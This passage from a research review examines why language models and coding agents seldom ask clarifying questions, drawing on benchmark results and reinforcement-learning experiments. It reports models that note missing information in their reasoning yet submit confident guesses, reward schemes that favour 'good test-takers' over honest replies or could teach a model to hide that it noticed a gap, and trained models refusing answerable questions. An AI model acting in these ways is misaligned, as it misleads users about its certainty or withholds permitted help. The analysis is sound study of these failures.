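An average of 0.46 means that Qwen3-235B-A22B asked questions on at most 46% of the problems, even though the prompt required it to ask about unclear ones. If this low rate is typical of large Qwen models, agentic training may have had less question-asking to reduce in Qwen 3 Coder. However, the figure is not a baseline for Ambig-SWE, because these problems are self-contained and involve no code repository or agent tools.

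GPT-5 asked fewer questions than GPT-4o, which is consistent with a decline between generations, but they are different models, and Fang and colleagues tested GPT-5 only with extended reasoning. The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the same model with reasoning on and off, and they differ only slightly. Reasoning before answering is therefore unlikely to explain why that model rarely asked, but this comparison doesn't measure the effect of being trained to reason.

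*ClarEval* doesn't supply the missing comparison either. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eleven models and coding agents on deliberately ambiguous programming tasks, but none was a chat-tuned sibling of Qwen 3 Coder. The benchmark's system prompt tells the model to ask about missing details and not to guess. With that instruction, Qwen 3 Coder's first questions covered 82% of the key information about what the user wanted, compared with a range of 77–87% across the whole group.

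This supports the view that the Qwen3-Coder family can recognise incomplete requests and ask about them, at least on short tasks outside an agent harness. The exact scores may be unreliable, because the table that breaks down coverage of the user's main aims by type of ambiguity has the same figures as a table for a different measure, the detection of missing technical details. Li and colleagues measured coverage rather than how often a model asked anything, and they don't report how often models asked unnecessary questions on complete tasks.

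### Later tests of coding agents

All six models in Ambig-SWE date from 2024 or 2025. King and Flanigan have since reused its 500 issues and its interactive agent, though mostly with models from 2025. They replaced each issue with a short opening request and gave every agent a tool for messaging a simulated user. They compared the standard OpenHands agent with the interactive agent from Ambig-SWE, which is instructed to resolve ambiguity with the user.

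| Model | Issues resolved, standard agent | Issues resolved, interactive agent | Average dialogue turns, standard | Average dialogue turns, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 23.2% | 25.4% | 3.6 | 2.6 |

The standard agents rarely sought information, according to a classifier that labelled their messages, so having a messaging tool was evidently not enough to make them ask. The interactive prompt increased the number of turns for the other three models but reduced it for Qwen 3 Coder 30B, which also gained the least. The much larger Qwen 3 Coder was similarly rigid in Ambig-SWE, but the smaller version at least exchanged messages with the user.

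The number of dialogue turns only roughly measures how many questions a model asks, because turns also include greetings, summaries and offers of further help. GPT-5's count is high partly because it had trouble ending conversations properly, although King and Flanigan also found that it often asked unnecessary questions. Every conversation in their benchmark starts from an incomplete request, so the benchmark cannot provide a false positive rate like the one in Ambig-SWE.

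Models released in 2026 still often need prompting to ask for clarification. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested ambiguous requests outside software engineering and found that models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tended to answer in the first turn when nothing in the prompt hinted at ambiguity.

*CONTRA* (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on programming tasks in two harnesses and scored how well its questions matched the ones each task required. The F1 score, which falls when a model misses necessary questions or asks unnecessary ones, was similar in both, at 9.6% in Claude Code and 10.6% in OpenHands. *CONTRA* also finds that models using the Ambig-SWE prompts or a later scaffold by Edwards and Schuster often miss necessary questions, because both methods let the model decide whether to ask.

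Trinh and colleagues ran the closest test of newer agents. They took 150 database tasks and 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, and added three to five gaps or contradictions to each. The agents could question a simulated human at any point. The researchers measured the share of gaps that an agent asked about and the share of its questions that were relevant to a gap, rather than an ask rate.

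| Model | Gaps asked about, software | Relevant questions, software | Gaps asked about, databases | Relevant questions, databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 23.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 47.5% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

All four models left most of the gaps in the software tasks unaddressed. The results also suggest that models don't always ask a question when they notice a problem. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

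GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, asked about fewer gaps than GPT-5.4, a general model from the same developer, in both software and database tasks, as the training explanation predicts. These are the most closely related models in the results. With complete information, both solved 67.3% of software tasks and 86.0% of database tasks, so a difference in overall task ability is unlikely to explain why the Codex model asked less.

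If the 1,131 gaps were split evenly between the two areas and each counted as an independent observation, the margin of error would be about ±5 points on the 3.5-point difference in software and about ±4.5 points on the 8.7-point difference in databases. Only the database difference would then be clearly larger than chance, and databases are further from the software work that a coding model specialises in. Trinh and colleagues do not describe how the two models' training differed, so the comparison does not show whether agentic reinforcement learning caused the difference.

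## Training-stage checkpoints of one open model: Tülu 3

Consecutive checkpoints from one training run differ by only one known training stage, so comparing them provides better evidence than comparing models like GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, released such checkpoints for its Tülu 3 models. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe how they turned Llama 3.1, a pretrained model from Meta, into an assistant in three stages:

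1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 prompts.
2. Preference tuning with DPO on several hundred thousand prompts.
3. RLVR on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs.

They published the training data as well, so anyone can look up what each stage taught.

### What AbstentionBench counts

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of these checkpoints. Their benchmark draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, mixed with answerable ones. The questions that call for abstention fall into six scenarios:

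- **Answer unknown:** which country will host the 2050 Olympics.
- **False premise:** when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
- **Stale:** the current audience score of a television series, which may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** who the most innovative living inventor is.
- **Underspecified context:** which of two students wants to study science, when the text only mentions that a counsellor advised them both.
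- **Underspecified intent:** when "we" last missed a college basketball tournament, with no team named.

Only the last two concern missing information, and even for those, a clarifying question is not always the best reply. In one underspecified-context item, the model is given a passage about annual events at the University of Chicago and must use only that passage to answer what happens every February. The right reply is that the passage doesn't mention a February event. The basketball question does call for a clarifying question, and Qwen 2.5 32B asked which team the user meant.

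The main measure is abstention recall, which is how often the model abstained on questions that called for it. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges each reply. Its verdicts matched human labels on 88% of sampled replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

The judge counts a clarifying question as abstention, along with "I don't know", a reply that covers several readings of the question, and an answer with enough caveats. Kirichenko and colleagues do not report these separately, so their results do not show how often a model asks for clarification. A model could ask far fewer questions and keep the same abstention recall by hedging more.

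### From the base model to RLVR

The table shows average abstention recall after each stage, with average accuracy on the answerable questions for comparison.

| Checkpoint | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After preference tuning | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

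RLVR lowered recall at both sizes, as the reward explanation predicts. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding clear-cut correct answers unduly influences how a model treats questions that don't have one. In all three kinds of RLVR task, the model gets no reward for pointing out that information is missing and has nobody to answer its questions.

The falls are small, however. Preference tuning had just added 10 points at each size, and RLVR then lowered the average by two points for the smaller model and one for the larger. Because the published averages are rounded, the true fall could be from one to three points for the smaller model and from zero to two for the larger. The averages have no margins of error, and Kirichenko and colleagues sampled the replies with a single random seed.

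The judge's mistakes probably make the differences look slightly smaller than they are. On the human-labelled sample, it caught 83% of abstentions, and 86% of the replies it flagged were real abstentions. Given its 88% accuracy, it must have wrongly flagged about 9% of the other replies. If its error rates were the same for every checkpoint, a measured difference would be about 74% of the true one (0.83 − 0.09), so a measured fall of two points would mean a true fall of just under three.

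Other scores moved by similar amounts during the same stage. Lambert and colleagues report that RLVR lowered the 8B model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.1 points and its safety score by 1.7. The 405B model's safety score rose by 1.2. A change of one or two points in abstention could therefore be ordinary drift.

But Tülu 3 also received only a little reinforcement learning. The 70B model scored 93.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, both before and after RLVR, and gained only 0.7 points on the harder MATH problems. We might expect a stage that barely changed the skills it targeted to have little effect on anything else, and these results can't show what a much longer stage would do.

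#### The earlier fall on missing context

When the context lacked a necessary detail, the model's abstention recall fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any reinforcement learning, and was still lower after post-training than before it. In most of the other scenarios, recall improved through SFT and preference tuning.

The 8B averages hide this because they drop by only one point between the base model and SFT. Counting subsets separately, 12 of the benchmark's 30 question sets have underspecified context. If the average weights all 30 equally, a hypothetical 10-point gain on each of the other 18 and a 17.5-point fall on each of these 12 would produce the same one-point drop.

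Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contained too few prompts with missing context. The published mixture is consistent with that. About 334,000 of its prompts, more than a third, are for mathematical reasoning, while about 11,000, or 1.2%, come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. Imitating that many worked solutions could teach a model to produce an answer whether or not it has the information it needs. Nobody has confirmed this by retraining Tülu 3 with more incomplete prompts.

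The comparison between the base model and SFT is also less controlled than the one between preference tuning and RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues applied a chat format to the instruction-tuned models, and a base model has not learned to use that format. Some of the change during SFT could therefore come from the input format.

Overlap with CoCoNot may also have inflated recall after the first two stages, because its training examples were in both the SFT and preference data and seven of its test subsets are in AbstentionBench. The RLVR data included no CoCoNot examples, so part of the later decline could be the model losing what it had learned from those examples earlier. The overlap is unlikely to explain the fall on underspecified context, since none of the seven subsets belongs to that scenario.

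Meta's own chat versions of Llama 3.1 show how much the earlier training stages can matter. They start from the same base models as Tülu 3 and, according to Kirichenko and colleagues, went through repeated rounds of SFT and DPO. The 8B version reached an abstention recall of 66%, while Tülu 3 8B was at 53% before RLVR began. That 13-point gap between two developers' recipes is several times larger than the change during RLVR. Abstention recall isn't the ask rate, but the gap is evidence for the rival explanation that developers set the habit of asking before any reinforcement learning.

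### Reasoning models that learned by imitation

AbstentionBench is better known for the larger figure in its abstract, which reports that "reasoning fine-tuning" lowers abstention by 24% on average. That figure comes from two reasoning models, each compared with the chat model its developers started from.

| Reasoning model | Starting model | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | 46% |
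| s1.1 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 71% | 43% |

The two models' abstention rates fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, an average of 24. These are relative declines of about 30% and 39%.

Neither model in the table had a reinforcement learning stage of its own for reasoning, so this is not direct evidence of the effect of reinforcement learning. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek trained R1, the teacher, with reinforcement learning, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the distilled models received only supervised fine-tuning, on 800,000 samples generated with R1.

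The s1 recipe was much smaller. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. For s1.1, the version tested in AbstentionBench, they replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1 (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

The larger of the two falls came with a short course of imitation training that used no reward. The training examples may help explain this, because the student repeatedly imitates a teacher committing to a wrong answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept traces that ended in wrong answers because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning, and their grader marked only 63% of the answers in the s1.1 data as correct.

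The result also does not rule out reinforcement learning as a cause. R1's own training could have produced the habit of always answering, and fine-tuning on its traces could have passed that habit on. To test this, researchers could fine-tune the same starting model on the same questions, using answers from a teacher trained without reinforcement learning. Unlike its distilled students, the full DeepSeek-R1 tested in NoisyToolBench went through reinforcement learning itself.

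AbstentionBench also tested o1, a commercial reasoning model. Muennighoff and colleagues note that OpenAI describes its approach to o1 as large-scale reinforcement learning. o1's abstention recall was 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69% and at least 20 points above both distilled models. OpenAI has not published the rest of o1's training, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning for reasoning necessarily destroys abstention.

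#### Effects of the test procedure

The way Kirichenko and colleagues ran the reasoning models may account for some of the gap. They allowed up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning and then forced the model to reply. For s1.1, they also started the reply with "Final Answer:", which prompts an answer rather than a question. The chat model in the comparison received no such cue.

On one set of unanswerable mathematics problems, s1.1 abstained less as its reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, while its accuracy on answerable problems improved. Training cannot explain this change, because every run used the same checkpoint. Reasoning effort had an inconsistent effect on o1, whose recall on altered science questions was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

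The reasoning traces also show that models sometimes answer even after identifying that information is missing. One problem is to find how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving, but it omits the ladder's length and the speed of its base. In its trace, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing and that the user might have forgotten it. It then tried lengths common in textbook exercises, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options and picked one. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge the traces as well as the replies, it found more expressions of uncertainty than in the replies alone.

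This suggests that some of the lost abstention can be recovered. A system prompt that told models to say "I don't know" when evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, raised abstention recall for both chat and reasoning models. The test doesn't show how much of the increase came from clarifying questions.

### Comparing the checkpoints of an agent

Tülu 3's RLVR stage involved no tools, so its result can't substitute for evidence from agentic training. An equivalent test for agents would take checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, give them incomplete tasks and an ask-user tool, and count the clarifying questions.

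A pretrained model may already have learned from records of agents at work, so the starting checkpoint may not show how a model behaves without agentic training. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tracked nine checkpoints of a model they were pretraining. In the third of five stages, they added data resembling such records and lengthened the training context. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10% to 27%, and it edited files and ran tests more often. If such records seldom show an agent consulting a user, the habit of not asking for clarification could begin in pretraining.

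Qin and colleagues also compared pretrained and fully trained versions of two models. The pretrained versions explicitly submitted a finished solution in 21% and 27% of attempts, and the fully trained versions did so in 52% and 89%, respectively. They call the comparison descriptive because the pretrained versions used a different agent setup. They compared behaviours such as edits, tests and submissions, but not questions to a user.

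#### Separating willingness from need

An agent may ask less after reinforcement learning because it has become less inclined to ask or because it has become better at finding the missing facts itself.

A method from Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, could separate the two. In a checkpoint handoff, one checkpoint works partway through a task, and then either it or another checkpoint continues from an identical copy of the history. Liu and Qian applied this to agents' success rates, using released pairs of SFT and reinforcement learning checkpoints. In simulated household tasks, the reinforcement learning checkpoint got within two actions of success about six times as often as the SFT checkpoint, and it was also better at finishing from identical positions.

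The same design would work for questions:

1. Prepare each task in a complete and an incomplete version.
2. Let one checkpoint explore the project for a fixed number of steps, without editing anything or contacting the user.
3. Copy the resulting history and let both checkpoints continue from it, now with editing tools, an ask-user tool and a simulated user.
4. Record whether each asks a question, and repeat with the other checkpoint doing the exploring.

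Here are hypothetical ask rates on the incomplete tasks:

| Who explored | SFT checkpoint continues | RL checkpoint continues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 40% | 30% |
| RL checkpoint | 20% | 15% |

An ordinary comparison would report only that the ask rate fell from 40% to 15%. Write *Q*(*e*, *c*) for the ask rate when checkpoint *e* explores and checkpoint *c* continues. The total change then splits into two parts:

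*Q*(RL, RL) − *Q*(SFT, SFT) = [*Q*(SFT, RL) − *Q*(SFT, SFT)] + [*Q*(RL, RL) − *Q*(SFT, RL)]

The first bracket, −10 points here, compares the two checkpoints in the same situation. The second, −15 points, is the effect of the earlier exploration. Comparing the checkpoints on histories from the RL checkpoint instead gives −5 and −20 points. Reduced willingness to ask would therefore account for 5 to 10 of the 25 points, and better exploration for most of the rest.

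The exploration effect would need a further check, because a history might reduce questions either by supplying the missing fact or by including a confident assumption that the next checkpoint uses. Researchers could tell these apart by searching each history for the fact. They could also use the complete versions of the tasks to check whether the lost questions had been useful.

The experiment would need more tasks than Liu and Qian used. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% takes about 350 tasks per condition, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Their larger test had 180, enough to detect a fall of about 14 percentage points. Running both checkpoints on the same histories should reduce the number of tasks required.

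#### Which checkpoints to test

Liu and Qian's pairs are the obvious candidates. They come from two training projects, Agent-STAR and SkillRL. Agent-STAR has models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters that plan trips using tools, and SkillRL has a 7-billion-parameter model for the household tasks. None of these models is a coding agent, so the results might not carry over to software work.

*Klear-AgentForge* (2025), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a training run closer to the coding agents in Ambig-SWE. The team fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-8B on examples of tool use and programming, then used reinforcement learning. A test would need to compare the fine-tuned checkpoint with the final model, and it would measure more than one stage because the team trained separate versions for different kinds of task and merged them.

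This run is especially relevant because one of its two rewards can penalize the agent for asking the user a question. The first is an outcome reward for completing the task in the correct format. The second scores individual steps on tasks with a known sequence of tool calls, and gives 1 only if the agent's call matches the reference exactly. If the agent asks a question instead of making the reference call, that step scores 0, even if the question would not have harmed the final result. The penalty is reasonable for those tasks because the correct call is already known. Testing the checkpoints on incomplete tasks would show whether the agent also stops asking when it lacks the information to choose the right call.

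## Reinforcement learning on problems that always have an answer

RLVR lowered abstention in Tülu 3 by only a point or two, but experiments designed to test for this effect have found much larger drops. Researchers in these experiments train a model on math problems that all have an answer, then test it on problems that have none, often because a necessary fact is missing.

### Refusals before and after training

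Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems and measured how often each replied "I don't know" to unanswerable questions before and after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had been tuned for chat, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had not. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

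The study used three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP contains school-level word problems, and SelfAware contains factual questions such as where all aliens live. The researchers created the third, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems to delete a key fact, make one vague or introduce a contradiction. One problem describes a row of consecutive whole numbers with one number erased, gives the average of the rest and asks which number is missing. The altered version omits the starting number. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

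After training, all four models refused less on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the UMWP problems, for example, fell from 30% to 8%. With 600 problems, the margin of error on that 22-point fall is about ±4 points. The models' average refusal rates across the three sets were only between 0% and 20% before training, so the fall of "more than 80%" in the abstract is relative.

The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones from SUM. The table shows refusal rates after each kind of training.

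| Model | UMWP, answerable only | UMWP, 10% SUM | SelfAware, answerable only | SelfAware, 10% SUM | SUM test, answerable only | SUM test, 10% SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 1% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 2% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 0% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 0% | 1% |

The two kinds of training differed only in the mix of problems, so this is the kind of controlled comparison the reward explanation needs. But the study measures refusals, and it counts only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box. It would record a request for the starting number as a failure to refuse.

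### Why the reply disappears

The reward is 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. If every training problem has an answer, saying "I don't know" always gets a reward of 0.

Song and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each attempt's reward with a second network's prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with a group's average. The result for refusing is the same as for asking a question that nobody answers. If a model refuses in a share *q* of attempts and answers correctly in a share *p* of the others, refusing has an average advantage of −(1 − *q*)*p*, ignoring a small penalty for drifting from the original model. This is negative whenever the model has any chance of answering correctly. On a problem it can never solve, refusing is still no better than guessing, because both have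 an advantage of zero.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* makes the same criticism of right-or-wrong rewards, arguing that they produce "good test-takers" instead of "honest communicators". It proposes training a model to estimate its chance of being right and to abstain when the estimate falls below a threshold set by the user. A penalty for wrong answers would also create a threshold. If a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost *c* points and a refusal scored 0, refusing would have the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right was below *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), or one half for a penalty of 1.

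The arithmetic explains the drop in refusals only for the training problems. Refusals also become rarer on unanswerable problems, which the model never saw in training, and this is evidence that the learned behaviour generalises. An agent trained only on complete tasks would have to generalise in the same way to stop asking for clarification on incomplete ones.

The 10% mixture shows that a model can learn to tell unanswerable problems from answerable ones. Three of the models trained on it refused most unanswerable mathematics problems and still answered most of the problems they could solve before. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would earn 0.1 on average by always refusing and 0.9*p* by always answering, where *p* is its accuracy on answerable problems, so always refusing would earn more only if *p* was below 11%. The models averaged between 36% and 55% on the answerable test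 sets after ordinary training, so the reward would have favoured always answering.

The evidence from SelfAware is weaker. All the answerable questions in the evaluation are about mathematics, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware. Refusal rates of 94% and 99% therefore don't show how well a model judges which factual questions to refuse.

Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable lowered accuracy modestly, by zero to five points on the grade-school problems in GSM8K and by three to ten points on a harder set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, and with 30% it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions. Replacing half of the training problems with unanswerable ones reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from about 55% to 45%.

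### Further tests of answer-only training

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) provides a second example of refusals disappearing. Before further training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 9.4% of the unanswerable test questions. Supervised fine-tuning on 4,600 examples, including refusals that explained what was missing, raised this to 51.9%. A version trained without unanswerable problems refused only 4.4%. If its reinforcement learning started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, that stage removed more than nine-tenths of the refusals.

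However, their reward was harsher than the one in the Hallucination Tax experiment. A model lost a point for replying "I don't know" to an answerable problem but lost nothing for a wrong answer. Without unanswerable problems in the mix, this reward punished every refusal, so the result overstates the effect of an ordinary outcome reward.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got less consistent results in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. They wrote a benchmark of 274 problems with a missing premise and had GPT-5 sort each reply into one of five scored categories: a silent guess (0), a guess with a stated assumption (25), a refusal (50), an answer expressed in terms of the unknown quantity (75), and a clarifying question (100). PPO on answerable problems alone reduced the average score from 22.8 to 8.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 29.2 to 5.3 for Qwen3-14B. Since each clarifying question scores 100, the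 larger model asked one on at most 5.3% of problems after training.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct moved the other way, from 3.3 to 6.2, but it started so low that it could hardly have fallen. Tong and colleagues had first fine-tuned both Qwen models, but not Llama, on their own synthetic data, so the Qwen models may have started with habits they had just learned from that data.

Even in Qwen3-8B, the drop in refusals depended on the prompt. When the prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know", its score for refusing unanswerable problems rose from 72.6 to 74.1 on UMWP and from 45.8 to 52.1 on SUM after the same answer-only training. Song and colleagues also gave their models this invitation but found large drops. The two teams started from different models, and Tong and colleagues used a version of their broader rubric instead of requiring one exact phrase. At least in this model, answer-only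 training changed replies given without the invitation much more than the ability to refuse when invited.

Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, also report that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models invent more false statements. This supports the general concern, but inventing false statements is less closely related to failing to ask for clarification than failing to refuse is.

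### Noticing a gap without acting on it

A model that guesses an answer may still have noticed that information was missing. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and compared models' replies to the complete and incomplete versions. They counted a reply as abstaining if it identified the missing premise and then either declined to answer or asked for more information.

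| Model | Average tokens, complete | Average tokens, incomplete | Abstained on incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| s1.1 32B | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |

The four reasoning models wrote roughly two to four times as much when a number was missing, while the two chat models wrote about the same amount either way. The extra reasoning did not reliably lead the models to abstain. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2.

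Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often noted the missing premise early, then reread the question and guessed what the user might have meant. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to label the sentences in each reasoning trace, and found that the first mention of missing information came within about the first quarter of the trace. Training on answerable problems might teach models to continue after noticing a gap, because it doesn't reward them for noticing but sometimes rewards them for working until they reach a number.

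But the comparison is between different models, and two rows of the table count against a simple link between reinforcement learning and less frequent abstention. OpenAI's o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o despite its large-scale reinforcement learning, and s1.1, which learned by imitation, abstained about as rarely as DeepSeek-R1.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions within six model families. The reasoning versions did worse at abstaining relative to answering, which the researchers attribute to reasoning training. One of the reasoning versions is a distilled DeepSeek model that learned by imitation, so the result does not isolate the effect of training with a reward.

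### Rewards for other replies

If the reward explanation is right, rewarding replies other than an answer should make models give them again. The table compares three reward rules for an incomplete problem, omitting the separate point that Abstain-R1 awards for correct formatting. ACA-RL (Ask-Condition-Abstain Reinforcement Learning) is Tong and colleagues' method.

| Reply to an incomplete problem | SUM training | Abstain-R1 | ACA-RL |
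|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact, without "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Answers in terms of the unknown quantity | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" alone | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Guesses and states the assumption | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Guesses silently | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |

SUM training gives a plain clarifying question the same score as a silent guess, so it could make a model both refuse more and ask less. Abstain-R1 also requires a refusal first, although the explanation that follows may be a question. Of the three, only ACA-RL rewards a question on its own.

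Abstain-R1, trained with reinforcement learning on data in which about 30% of the problems were unanswerable, refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% for the original 3-billion-parameter model. It also correctly identified the missing information in 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on them. But a version trained without unanswerable problems reached 67.5%, so including them lowered accuracy by about ten points. Abstain-R1 also refused 20.4% of answerable questions, while the version trained without unanswerable problems refused 0.5%.

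The penalty for unnecessary refusals kept this figure from being higher. Without the penalty, the model refused 36.2% of answerable questions and its accuracy dropped to 46.1%. A reward for clarifying questions would have the same problem, since an agent could earn it by asking about everything.

ACA-RL raised the average score on Tong and colleagues' benchmark to 51.7 for Qwen3-8B, 57.2 for Qwen3-14B and 53.6 for Llama. All three scored below 10 after answer-only training. About 30% of the training problems had a missing premise. Accuracy on GSM8K was 2.4, 4.2 and 2.7 points lower, respectively, than with answer-only training, while scores on a harder competition set differed by less than one point.

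The average score doesn't show how often the models asked questions. A model would score 50 by refusing every problem. Qwen3-8B's 51.7 could come from asking on 52% of problems and silently guessing on the rest, or from refusing 93% and answering the other 7% in terms of the unknown, without asking anything. Tong and colleagues found that refusals appeared early in training, while questions and conditional answers increased more gradually. Training with a simpler reward that credited only "I don't know" gave a score of 48.7, so rewarding questions added little on this measure.

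Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping soon after they noticed a gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × *correct* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*

Here *correct* is 1 for the right answer to a complete problem or an abstention on an incomplete one, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence mentions it, the last term is zero. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 5 and abstains after sentence 20 gets 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 6, it gets 0.917.

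The rule could inadvertently teach a model to stop mentioning gaps, because a model that mentions the gap in sentence 5 of 20 and guesses anyway gets 0.125, while one that guesses without ever mentioning it gets 0.5. This effect does not seem to have dominated in practice, because the models mostly learned to stop sooner and did not mention the gap later than before.

Across four models, this efficiency reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened reasoning by 44%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about three points. A plain reward for correctness, applied to the same mixture of problems, improved abstention more. For the 4-billion-parameter models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and false premises, abstention recall rose from 69% to 77% with the efficiency reward and to 85% with the plain one. The clear benefit of the efficiency term was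 shorter reasoning. It did not preserve accuracy any better, since the plain reward lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only about two points. The rise in abstention more likely came from including unanswerable problems, which made up about 60% of the training data, and rewarding abstention on them.

Prompting can also recover these replies. Liang and colleagues raised the untrained 3B model's refusal rate from 9.4% to 59.2% by putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable.

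### From mathematics problems to agents

These experiments make the reward explanation more plausible for agents by showing that training on answerable problems can make a model refuse less on unanswerable ones, and that changing the mix of problems can reverse this. They don't show that agents come to ask fewer clarifying questions in the same way, because the problems take a single turn and no user replies. ACA-RL rewards a question as a final response but doesn't train the model to use the reply.

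Some differences between mathematics problems and agentic tasks suggest that training discourages agents from asking questions less than it discourages models from answering "I don't know". In a mathematics problem, "I don't know" ends the attempt and forfeits the point. An agent can ask a question, get no useful reply and still finish the task, as in the OpenHands evaluation setup described earlier. The agent may also find the missing fact in the project's files, which would make a question unnecessary.

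The pressure to guess could also be stronger in software tasks. In the Hallucination Tax experiment, the answer-only training set contained no deliberately incomplete problems, so the loss of refusals must have carried over from training on complete ones. Software tasks built from real bug reports often omit information, and the reward then directly reinforces any guess that passes the hidden tests, as in the export example. Such guesses may succeed fairly often because software conventions narrow the options.

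There is some evidence of similar problems with tools. Yin (2026) reports in *The Reasoning Trap* that current methods of improving reasoning also increase tool hallucination, in which a model calls a tool that doesn't exist or doesn't suit the task. The model goes ahead without something the task requires, as it does when it guesses a missing number, but this is a different behaviour from failing to ask the user.

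The effect of a small share of unanswerable problems also limits what we can infer from a developer's use of reinforcement learning. Three of the four models that Song and colleagues trained almost stopped refusing when every problem was answerable, but had refusal rates of 70% or more when one problem in ten was unanswerable. Two agents trained with the same algorithm on equally many tasks could therefore differ greatly in how they handle missing information, depending on whether a few of those tasks rewarded pointing it out.

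## Reinforcement learning with a user available to answer

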